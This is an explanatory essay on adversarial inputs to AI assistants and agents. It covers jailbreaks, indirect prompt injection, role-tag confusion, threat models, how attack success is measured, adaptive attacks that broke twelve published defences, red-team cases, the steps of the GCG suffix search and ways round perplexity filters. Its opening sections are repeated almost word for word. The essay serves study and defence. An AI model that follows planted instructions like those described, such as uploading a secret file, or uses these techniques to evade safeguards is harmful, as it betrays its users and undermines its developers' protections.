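# Which adversarial inputs actually matter for deployed assistants and agents

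## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the parts of a threat model

An adversarial input is text or other content that someone creates to make an AI system do something its developer or user does not want. The systems discussed here run on large language models, which are programs that take in text and continue it. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, uses the model to answer a user in conversation. An agent also uses tools to take actions, such as browsing websites, sending email or running code.

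Researchers have published many ways of building adversarial inputs, but the people who attack real products use only some of them. Which ones matter for a given product depends on who is attacking, what the attacker can see, and how often they can try. Security researchers write down these assumptions in a threat model.

### How text reaches the model

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The model first receives a system prompt, in which the developer sets out what the product is for and what it must not do, followed by the user's message. The model then writes a request to its browsing tool, and the software around the model fetches the page and adds its text to the earlier text. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, that is added too. An assistant that searches the web or opens files works in much the same way. The model receives all of this as one sequence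 of tokens, which are words and fragments of words, and produces the next token at each step.

Developers put special tags around each stretch of text to give it a role, such as system, user or tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that these roles are meant to carry privilege. A system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as commands. But the tags are just more input to the model. Developers train models to respect the ranking, but training produces only a tendency, which is much weaker than a rule enforced by other software.

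Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database cannot execute the data. Language models have no such separation. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next token, without distinguishing data from instructions, so the problem may never be fully fixed.

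Ye and colleagues found that models internally represent text that sounds like a user as user text, largely regardless of its role tag. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag around a given token from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was identical under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then wrapped real users' messages in the tag for tool output. If the tags governed how the model represents text, the probe should have classified these messages as tool output. Instead, across four models, it gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, while the tool role stayed below 20%.

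This seems to matter for behaviour too. The same team hid one fixed command, to upload a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the framing around the command, and some of the 212 framings included a claim that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least user-like and 70% when it rated it most user-like.

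Models do often ignore commands in web pages. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, all but one of the models followed a plain injected command at most 2% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned to recognise familiar attacks. When they added a passage imitating the model's own reasoning, the attack success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. I think the two results are compatible, because a model can recognise known attacks even if it is bad at identifying who is speaking. The probes cover only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may distinguish the roles more clearly.

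## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the parts of a threat model

An adversarial input is text or other content that someone creates to make an AI system do what its developer or user does not want. Assistants and agents both run on large language models, which are programs that take in text and continue it. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, answers a user in conversation. An agent also takes actions through tools, such as browsing websites, sending email or running code.

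Researchers have published many ways to build adversarial inputs, but attackers of real products use only some of them. Which ones matter for a given product depends on who is attacking, what they can see, and how often they can try. Security researchers write these assumptions down in a threat model.

### How text reaches the model

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The model first receives a system prompt, in which the developer sets out what the product is for and what it must not do, and then the user's message. The model writes a request to its browsing tool, and the software around the model fetches the page and adds the page's text to everything that came before. Any reasoning the model writes out before answering becomes part of the input too. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words, and at each step it produces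 the next token. Assistants that search the web or open files work in much the same way.

Developers put special tags around each stretch of text to give it a role, such as system, user or tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that these roles carry different levels of privilege. A system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as commands. But the tags are only more input to the model. Developers train models to respect the ranking, and training produces a tendency to do so, which is much weaker than a rule that separate software enforces.

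Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database cannot execute the data. Language models have no such separation. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token, so the problem may never be fully fixed.

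Ye and colleagues measured how weak role tags are in practice. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a given token. Because the wording was identical in every case, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then wrapped real users' messages in the tag for tool output. If the tags governed how the model represents text, the probe should have classified these messages as tool output. Instead, across four models, it gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role never passed 20%. The models represented text that sounds like a user as user text, largely regardless of the tag.

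This seems to matter for behaviour too. The same team hid one fixed command, to upload a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the framing, and some of the 212 framings were just a statement that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least user-like and 70% when it rated the command most user-like.

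Models often ignore commands in web pages, which might suggest that they can identify who is speaking. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, all but one of the models followed a plain injected command at most 2% of the time. Ye and colleagues argue that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks. When they added a passage imitating the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. Their explanation is plausible, since a model can recognise known attacks and still be poor at identifying who is speaking. The probes cover only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate the roles more clearly.

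### Who attacks and who is harmed

A jailbreak is an input that a user uses to get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection consists of instructions that a third party places in content the system reads, so that the system follows them instead of the user's. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections also differ in the harm they do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) points out that jailbreaks mostly concern material that could hurt the public. Prompt injections hurt particular people, by leaking their private data, changing their files or sending email in their name. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate cheats the recruiter, who is the user, by hiding an instruction in the CV for the model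 to approve it.

An attack's wording alone does not determine whether it is a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Ye and colleagues' imitation reasoning worked both as a jailbreak, in chat messages asking for forbidden help, and as a prompt injection, in web pages that an agent would read.

Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, to describe a demonstration by Riley Goodside. A text submitted for translation contained an order to ignore the translation request, and the model followed the order. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the firm Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI that May as "command injection". *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) added the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that one person plants in material a system retrieves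 for another. Older writing also uses "prompt injection" for users' own attempts to trick a model, which is why the word "indirect" is still common.

The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections is harder to apply when a user copies a passage from a website and pastes it into a chat, unaware that the site has added an instruction to the copied text. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit of this kind against ChatGPT. It is a prompt injection because the user did not write the instruction and stands to be harmed by it. Classifying attacks by route would make it a jailbreak, since the instruction arrives in the user's own message and under the user's tag. This also makes it hard to defend against, because a model that faithfully ranks user messages above tool output will give the pasted passage the higher rank.

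The other case is a website owner who writes into a page that AI systems should not crawl it. Google found many such lines when it searched an archive of the public web. They work like other prompt injections, in that a third party puts an instruction where the system will read it, hoping to override what the user asked for. Owners have long stated such wishes in a file called robots.txt, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) notes that AI agents do not consistently respect it. The owner has a fair claim to decide who copies the site, and the user loses only a summary, so calling this prompt injection an attack seems a stretch. The word better fits another page Google found, which lures AI readers to a second page that sends them endless text, apparently to waste their resources.

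### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants and what means the attacker has. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines one for jailbreaks with three components: a criterion for success, a distribution over the harmful requests that attackers want answered, and the conditions under which attackers work. Most of the arguments are about the conditions.

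A threat model includes the attacker's goal. One attacker wants an assistant to explain how to make a weapon, and another wants an agent to forward a stranger's email. The second attacker has to cause an action in a system that someone else is using.

The knowledge part of a threat model describes what the attacker knows about the target, such as its system prompt, its filters and the tools it can call. Unlike a jailbreaker, who is the user, an attacker who poisons a web page may also have to guess what the user will ask for.

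Access comes in three levels, which Nasr and colleagues set out:

- White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The attacker can watch the model's internal states and compute gradients, which show how changes in the input would alter the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this.
- Black-box access with scores means sending inputs and receiving the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. The attacker can then see whether a change of wording brought the model a little closer to complying, even when the visible answer is still a refusal.
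- Black-box access with text only means seeing the answer and nothing more. An ordinary user of a chat product is in this position.

Someone who plants an instruction in a web page may have less access than any of these, because the model's answer goes to someone else. Attackers can make up for limited access by developing an input on a model whose weights they have and then trying it on a different one. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

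An attacker's query budget is the number of attempts they can make. It can be much larger in a laboratory than against a deployed product. GCG, a well-known white-box method that searches for a string of tokens to add to a request, takes 500 steps with 512 queries at each step, according to Nasr and colleagues, or 256,000 queries for a 20-token string. A researcher can run them on a private copy of the model, where queries aren't limited.

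Money and skill limit attackers in different ways. A person with no training can paste in a jailbreak that somebody else wrote, and a skilled person without computing power may still find a new one by hand. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can fail, not how much effort it takes. Whether that is the right attacker to plan for is disputed.

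The last part of a threat model is whether the attacker must avoid detection, and by whom. A jailbreaker has no other user to deceive but may have to evade the provider's monitoring. An attacker who plants an instruction in an email needs the recipient to miss both the instruction and what the agent does as a result.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which an attack works. The rate depends on the attacker's budget and on the judge, the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded.

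Suppose a test has 100 forbidden requests, and a model complies with each of them one time in a hundred. With one attempt per request and a faultless judge, the expected success rate is 1%. If the test instead allows 392 attempts per request and counts a request as answered when any attempt works, the same model has a 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, chance of answering each request.

Go back to a single attempt and swap in a worse judge, one that catches every real success but also flags a tenth of the failures. The expected rate is now 1% plus a tenth of 99%, which is about 11%. In general, if α is the true rate, the expected reported rate is

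(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which a research team reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG. The team's method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while GCG had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers increased. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. Some apparent jailbreak success may therefore come just from repeated attempts.

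Real judges vary at least as much as the invented one. The crudest kind checks whether an answer opens with a stock refusal phrase. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a case in which this check fails. A model asked for an advertisement to persuade children to eat laundry detergent instead warned parents to keep detergent away from them. The warning contained no stock phrase, so the checker scored it as a successful jailbreak. Language models are more capable judges, but they disagree with each other. In the same paper, the measured success rate for one refinement of GCG ranged from 6% to 88% when only the judge model changed.

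Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on the same 596 responses. The human annotators marked about 45% of them as harmful. Gao's figures imply that a classifier built for the task would have put the rate at 53%, and three general chat models would have put it at 36%, 8% and 3%. Those chat models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may well agree more closely with the human labels. Still, Gao's chat models mostly missed real harm, while Davis and colleagues worry chiefly about false alarms, so no single adjustment will correct published rates.

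An attack success rate also depends on the denominator. He and Zharmagambetov (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. The success rate per model was 100%, because at least one attempt succeeded against each of them.

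## Should a defence be judged by the strongest attacker or the likely one?

In the competition that He and Zharmagambetov report, attackers failed in about 97% of attempts but succeeded at least once against every model. Whether that result is good depends on which attacker a developer has in mind. Some security researchers judge a defence by the strongest possible attacker, while others judge it by the attackers it will probably face, who mostly use methods that take little effort and already work.

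### The argument for the strongest attacker

The worst-case standard comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but it cannot easily replace a design that has leaked. Applied to language models, the argument needs three premises:

1. Attackers adapt. When an attack fails, a determined person changes it and tries again, so a list of last year's attacks is a poor guide to next year's.
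2. Designs become known. Developers publish papers, employees talk, and outsiders can work out a good deal from the way a product refuses.
3. One success can be copied. Finding a jailbreak may take an expert weeks, but anyone can paste it in seconds.

Nasr and colleagues consider a defence secure if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, as with good encryption, but not if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

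Experience with image classifiers supports the premise that attackers adapt. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past seven of nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Some of the defences only spoiled the gradients that standard attacks relied on, so an attacker who worked around this could still fool the classifier.

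### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues think that language model researchers have forgotten this lesson. Many papers test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general-purpose search given little compute. The team instead adapted its attacks to each of 12 recent defences.

In each round of an automated attack, a language model proposes candidate texts, the attacker tries them on the defended system and scores the results, and the best candidates go back to the model for the next round. In the version used against agents, the model proposed eight candidates per round, a second model rated each from 1 to 10, and the search stopped after 800 queries. Another version retrained the attacking model during the attack and gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should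 stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from the rest | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside content | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective passage to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
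| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens text for attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens text for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a dummy task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |
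| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Most of these defences kept attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated office tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

The jump from 1% to over 95% hides large differences between models. The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. Even without Spotlighting, the fixed attack worked on that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defence and 28% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting helped very little even against the fixed attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, and the adaptive one succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting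 and 75% without it. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, and they may be right, but they did not test this.

The result for MELON gives some idea of how much secrecy helps a defence. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a plain request to summarise the content. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the content, and MELON flags an attack. When the attacking model had no description of this design, the search still succeeded 76% of the time on one model, because it happened to find texts that worked only in the real run. When the attacking model was given one, it soon began adding a condition that told the agent to ignore the instruction if it was only summarising, which raised the success rate to 95%.

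Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan of action before it reads any outside content. Planted text cannot change a plan that already exists, so this design would have blocked the attack in most of their scenarios, though such agents can handle fewer kinds of task. Nasr and colleagues also grant that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. But filters can also reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. With the PIGuard filter switched on, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of them, down from 74%.

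### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also offered $20,000 in prizes for manual attacks, and more than 500 people took part. Each of the 40 challenges paired a user's task with an attacker's task, and participants wrote a text for the agent to come across while it worked. They weren't told whether a defence was running, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls live, then revise the text and try again. Shorter texts scored more points.

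Human participants beat every challenge, finding 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison overstates the humans' advantage, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

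Most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, at most 2.4% of submissions worked in any challenge for which the team gives rates. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut the success rate per submission from 11.1% to 0.4%. Other defences did much worse. With Spotlighting on, success against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%, though perhaps only because more practised people tried the defended version.

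So MELON is broken by the worst-case standard, and a company that expects only casual attackers might still be very happy with it.

### The argument for the likely attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that papers on defending image classifiers mostly studied toy games. These papers typically assumed an attacker who receives an image and may alter it only slightly, a rule real attackers seldom have to obey. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright check, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want to see the fight and will tolerate the changes. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons to name at least one real situation where those rules apply.

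The boxing pirate can change the picture much more than the laboratory attacker can, so a realistic threat model is not always a weaker one. Gilmer and colleagues also suggest checking whether the attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal without fooling the model. If so, the threat model may leave out what matters for that system's security.

It also matters who moves first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a model to catch them. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the defence and look for a gap. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, is named after this second situation. With a deployed product, the two sides keep taking turns, so a company that can update its filter every week is better placed than one that releases a model and never updates it.

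In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue from economics. Any system will fail against someone with enough resources, so a company learns little from finding out that a defence can fail. A defence is useful because it raises the attacker's costs. Attackers weigh those costs against what they stand to gain, and take the cheapest route. Defenders have limited money and staff, so working on exotic attacks leaves them less time for common ones. In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that a defence is still worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

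Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, made the same point in an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. Berlin asked why anyone should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get through.

A real product can also be much harder to probe than a model in a laboratory. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four layers of spam defence, which look first for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual patterns of activity, and finally at the content itself. A spammer who sends thousands of test posts is likely to trip the check for automation before finding a gap in the content classifier. When Facebook blocks a post, the spammer usually cannot tell which layer caught it.

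Researchers rarely work under these conditions. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real systems, and 63% used images. Just three gave the cost of an attack in dollars.

### What phishers did to get past a detector

To find out what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned two and "adversarial machine learning" returned six, and they found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is still no concrete evidence of gradient attacks on systems that detect network intrusions.

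This is weak evidence, because people report only the failures they notice, and victims seldom learn how an attacker made an input. The team's other study provides better evidence about phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company gave the team access to the logs of a commercial detector, which compares screenshots of web pages with the look of well-known brands and sends doubtful cases to human analysts.

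The team restricted itself to the 40 domains that phishers targeted most often in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots independently, asking of each whether it could be an adversarial example, and met regularly to settle disagreements. They stopped when they had 100, which took 4,600 screenshots. The other 4,500 had confused the detector for duller reasons, such as a brand's new logo. The two researchers then tried to work out what the phishers had done to each of the 100 pages:

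| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Using multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Adding a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguising login words, for example by misspelling them | 6 |
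| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. None of the tactics requires any calculation, and phishers have used many of them for decades against software that reads text from images.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that nobody can be sure how a page was created without asking the person who made it. On their conference poster, they concede that real attackers may compute gradients after all, though nobody can yet prove it.

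The sample may also have missed the most successful attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this kind. It treats a page as phishing if the page scores high for resemblance to a brand it does not belong to, lets it through if it scores low, and queues the cases in between for an analyst. A phishing page that fooled the detector completely would score low and never reach the queue. If the detector in the 2022 study worked the same way, the sample excluded such pages, whether or not they were optimised.

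Attackers can also run an automated search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues, in reply to the economic argument, that an attacker could try random changes, keep whichever worked best and repeat. It assumes the attacker would otherwise proceed much as GCG does.

### Microsoft's red team

The phishing study predates ChatGPT, but Microsoft's AI red team reached a similar view about language models. The team attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses, and by October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods take a lot of computation and usually need white-box access, which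 most commercial products do not give outsiders.

In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when the team sent the instructions written over a picture.

Another operation attacked a whole application. The team first used prompt injections in languages with little training data to discover the names of the application's internal functions. It then used an injection to get the model to write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The team wrote all the injections by hand. An attack on the model alone would not have revealed this weakness, because the damage depended on what the surrounding software allowed.

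Red teamers are professionals imitating attackers, so their results are better evidence of what works than of what criminals do. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on forums far more widely than strings generated by GCG.

Nasr and colleagues would probably agree with most of this. They call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, used them against only one of the 12 defences, and recommend attacks written in ordinary language. The remaining disagreement is about whether to assume a skilled and persistent attacker. Such an attacker does not always need much persistence. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, it took a median of only 14 queries. However, the search had access to the agent's responses, which someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox cannot see.

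### Expected harm

The likely-attacker position can be put as a formula. For each kind of attack k, let N be the number of attempts in a year, p the share that succeed, and h the average harm per success. The expected harm is then the sum over all kinds of attack:

H = Σₖ Nₖ × pₖ × hₖ

Suppose a company runs an agent that handles customers' email. It faces 10,000 copied prompt injections a year, which succeed 2% of the time and do $100 of damage each. It also faces 20 attacks tailored to its product, which succeed 60% of the time and do $1,000 of damage each. The expected harm is

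10,000 × 0.02 × $100 + 20 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $20,000 + $12,000 = $32,000.

The company can afford one of two defences. A filter would cut the success rate of copied attacks to 0.2% but do nothing about tailored ones, leaving losses of $14,000 ($2,000 from copied attacks and $12,000 from tailored ones). Retraining the model would halve the success rate of tailored attacks but do nothing about copied ones, leaving losses of $26,000 ($20,000 from copied attacks and $6,000 from tailored ones). The filter is the better purchase, even though it would show no benefit in an adaptive test.

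Estimating p takes some care because an attack that gets past a detector may still have to fool a person, as a phishing page does. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without mentioning phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, while most people easily spotted others. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study with 470 people, whom they told to look for phishing. Participants recognised evasive pages from the 2022 collection more often than ordinary phishing pages. A blurred logo, for example, may get past the detector but make the victim suspicious.

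The main objection to the formula is that N, the number of attempts, can rise sharply once somebody finds a good method or packages it for others, because attackers respond to what works. In the example, the filter is better only while tailored attacks stay below 60 a year. At 60, either defence leaves $38,000 of expected harm. At 2,000, the filter leaves $1,202,000 and retraining leaves $620,000. The filter might cause the rise itself, because people whose copied attacks stop working have a reason to look for better ones.

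Past attack frequencies have already been a poor guide in this field. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the incident database in August 2022, a month before Willison named prompt injection and three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company that planned from the incidents recorded by then would have expected almost no prompt injections.

Someone who favours the likely-attacker standard can answer that N should be a forecast of what attackers will do once the defence is in place, based on how much effort an attack would take and what they would gain. This seems right, but making the forecast requires knowing how easy a strong attack has become, and the way to find out is to build one, as Nasr and colleagues did.

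### When each standard applies

The worst-case standard fits systems where one successful attack would be a catastrophe. Suppose an assistant could give real help with a biological weapon, and each attempt to extract that help has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working. After 100,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is about 63%, so a low success rate per attempt is not enough. The developer needs to know whether a working attack exists and whether anyone is likely to find it, and testing against a fixed list of old attacks cannot settle that.

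Expected harm is the better guide when successful attacks are common and each does little damage, as with spam or users tricking an assistant into swearing. A filter that stops nine in ten of these attacks is worth having even if an expert could beat it in an afternoon.

The right standard also depends on what the defence's makers claim. If they call it robust, they are including attackers who have studied it, so an adaptive attack is a fair test. If they claim only that it reduces routine abuse, it should be judged by how much routine abuse it stops and how many legitimate requests it blocks.

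The same model can need to be judged by the strongest attacker in one deployment and the likely one in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a language model used by one company as a creative writing assistant and by another to summarise patient records. A trick that makes the writing assistant produce something offensive is mostly an embarrassment. A similar trick that makes the medical tool leave an allergy out of a summary could kill someone, even if it works only once.

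## Naturalness: how ordinary an attack has to look

Researchers often require an adversarial input to look natural. The requirement comes from work on image classifiers, which surprisingly misclassified pictures that still looked normal to people. For text, "natural" can mean fluent, plausible or invisible, and few attackers need all three.

### Fluency, plausibility and invisibility

A text is fluent if a language model assigns its words about the same probabilities as the words of normal writing. It is plausible if it fits the conversation or document around it, and invisible if no person sees it.

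The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is higher for text that is less probable under a language model, but it is a poor guide to what people notice. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This film is good", which has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2. Changing "good" to "bad" raises it to 237. Adding an extra d to "good" raises it to 1,045, though most readers would hardly notice the typo and the meaning stays the same.

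A user attempting a jailbreak from their own account needs none of the three unless a filter or a moderator checks the input. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out that people do not check what goes into a language model, so an attacker gains little by making an attack invisible. They think a realistic threat model should instead limit how much computation the attacker can use.

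Someone who plants an instruction may have to hide it from human readers, like the job applicant with the doctored CV. The hidden instruction can be as blunt as the attacker likes, because only the model will read it. White text on a white background is often enough, since software that extracts a document's text usually ignores colour.

If people will see the planted text, it has to be plausible. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test in which 16 annotators, who knew what kinds of attack to expect, looked for signs of tampering in models' answers. They spotted attacks that inserted a stock passage 95% to 100% of the time. When a preamble had steered the whole answer, they flagged it only 14% of the time, barely more than the 12% for untouched answers. Someone skimming an email without looking for attacks would presumably catch fewer.

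Plausible wording can also sway the model, as Ye and colleagues found with planted commands that sounded like the user. An attacker whose text is hidden can therefore be blunt, but blunt commands aren't always the most effective.

### How GCG produces gibberish

Much of the debate about fluency began with GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the forbidden request unchanged and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A model that has written "Sure, here is" will often go on to give the help it would otherwise have refused.

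Let x be the request with its suffix and y the agreeable opening that the attacker wants. The search tries to minimise the loss

L(x) = −log p(y | x),

which falls as the opening becomes more probable. It works like this:

1. Start with a placeholder, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. For each position in the suffix, use the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most.
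3. Draw a batch of candidates at random from those replacements, each changing one token, and run them through the model to measure their actual loss.
4. Keep the best candidate and go back to step 2.

Step 3 is necessary because the gradient is only a rough guide. It describes the effect of a very small change, but the search can only swap a token for another or leave it alone.

With full access to Vicuna, a small open model, Zou and colleagues got harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests. They also tuned one suffix on several requests and models at once, which helped it work on models they did not have full access to.

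The loss doesn't reward readable text, so the search keeps any swap that makes the agreeable opening more probable. Only a tiny share of possible 20-token strings are sentences, so the result is usually a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code.

### Perplexity filters

The jumble looked like an easy target for a filter. For a text of t tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)).

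A perplexity of 100 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter rejects any input that scores above some threshold.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of over 1,400 GCG prompts. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially very short ones and those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. So they trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length, because GCG prompts are long and most harmless prompts with high perplexity are short. In testing, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

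A long, ordinary message can also hide a short suffix by lowering the input's average score. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) gives this as the reason for scoring a sliding window instead of the whole input. Jain and colleagues used windows of 10 tokens and flagged an input if any window scored too high. This filter caught every GCG attack, but it also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, compared with 6% for the plain filter. They thought this was too many to reject outright and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

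They then tested an attacker who knows about the filter. The search now minimised a weighted sum,

L = (1 − α) × L_target + α × L_perplexity,

where L_target is the original loss and a larger α puts more weight on fluency. With α at 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. With any more weight on fluency, the attack did no better than sending the bare request. Jain and colleagues concluded that GCG could not satisfy both demands at once, and left open whether a better search could.

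### A limit based on pairs of tokens

Published attacks varied so much in fluency and computing effort that comparing their success rates revealed little. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) applied the same fluency filter to all of them and adapted popular attacks to get past it.

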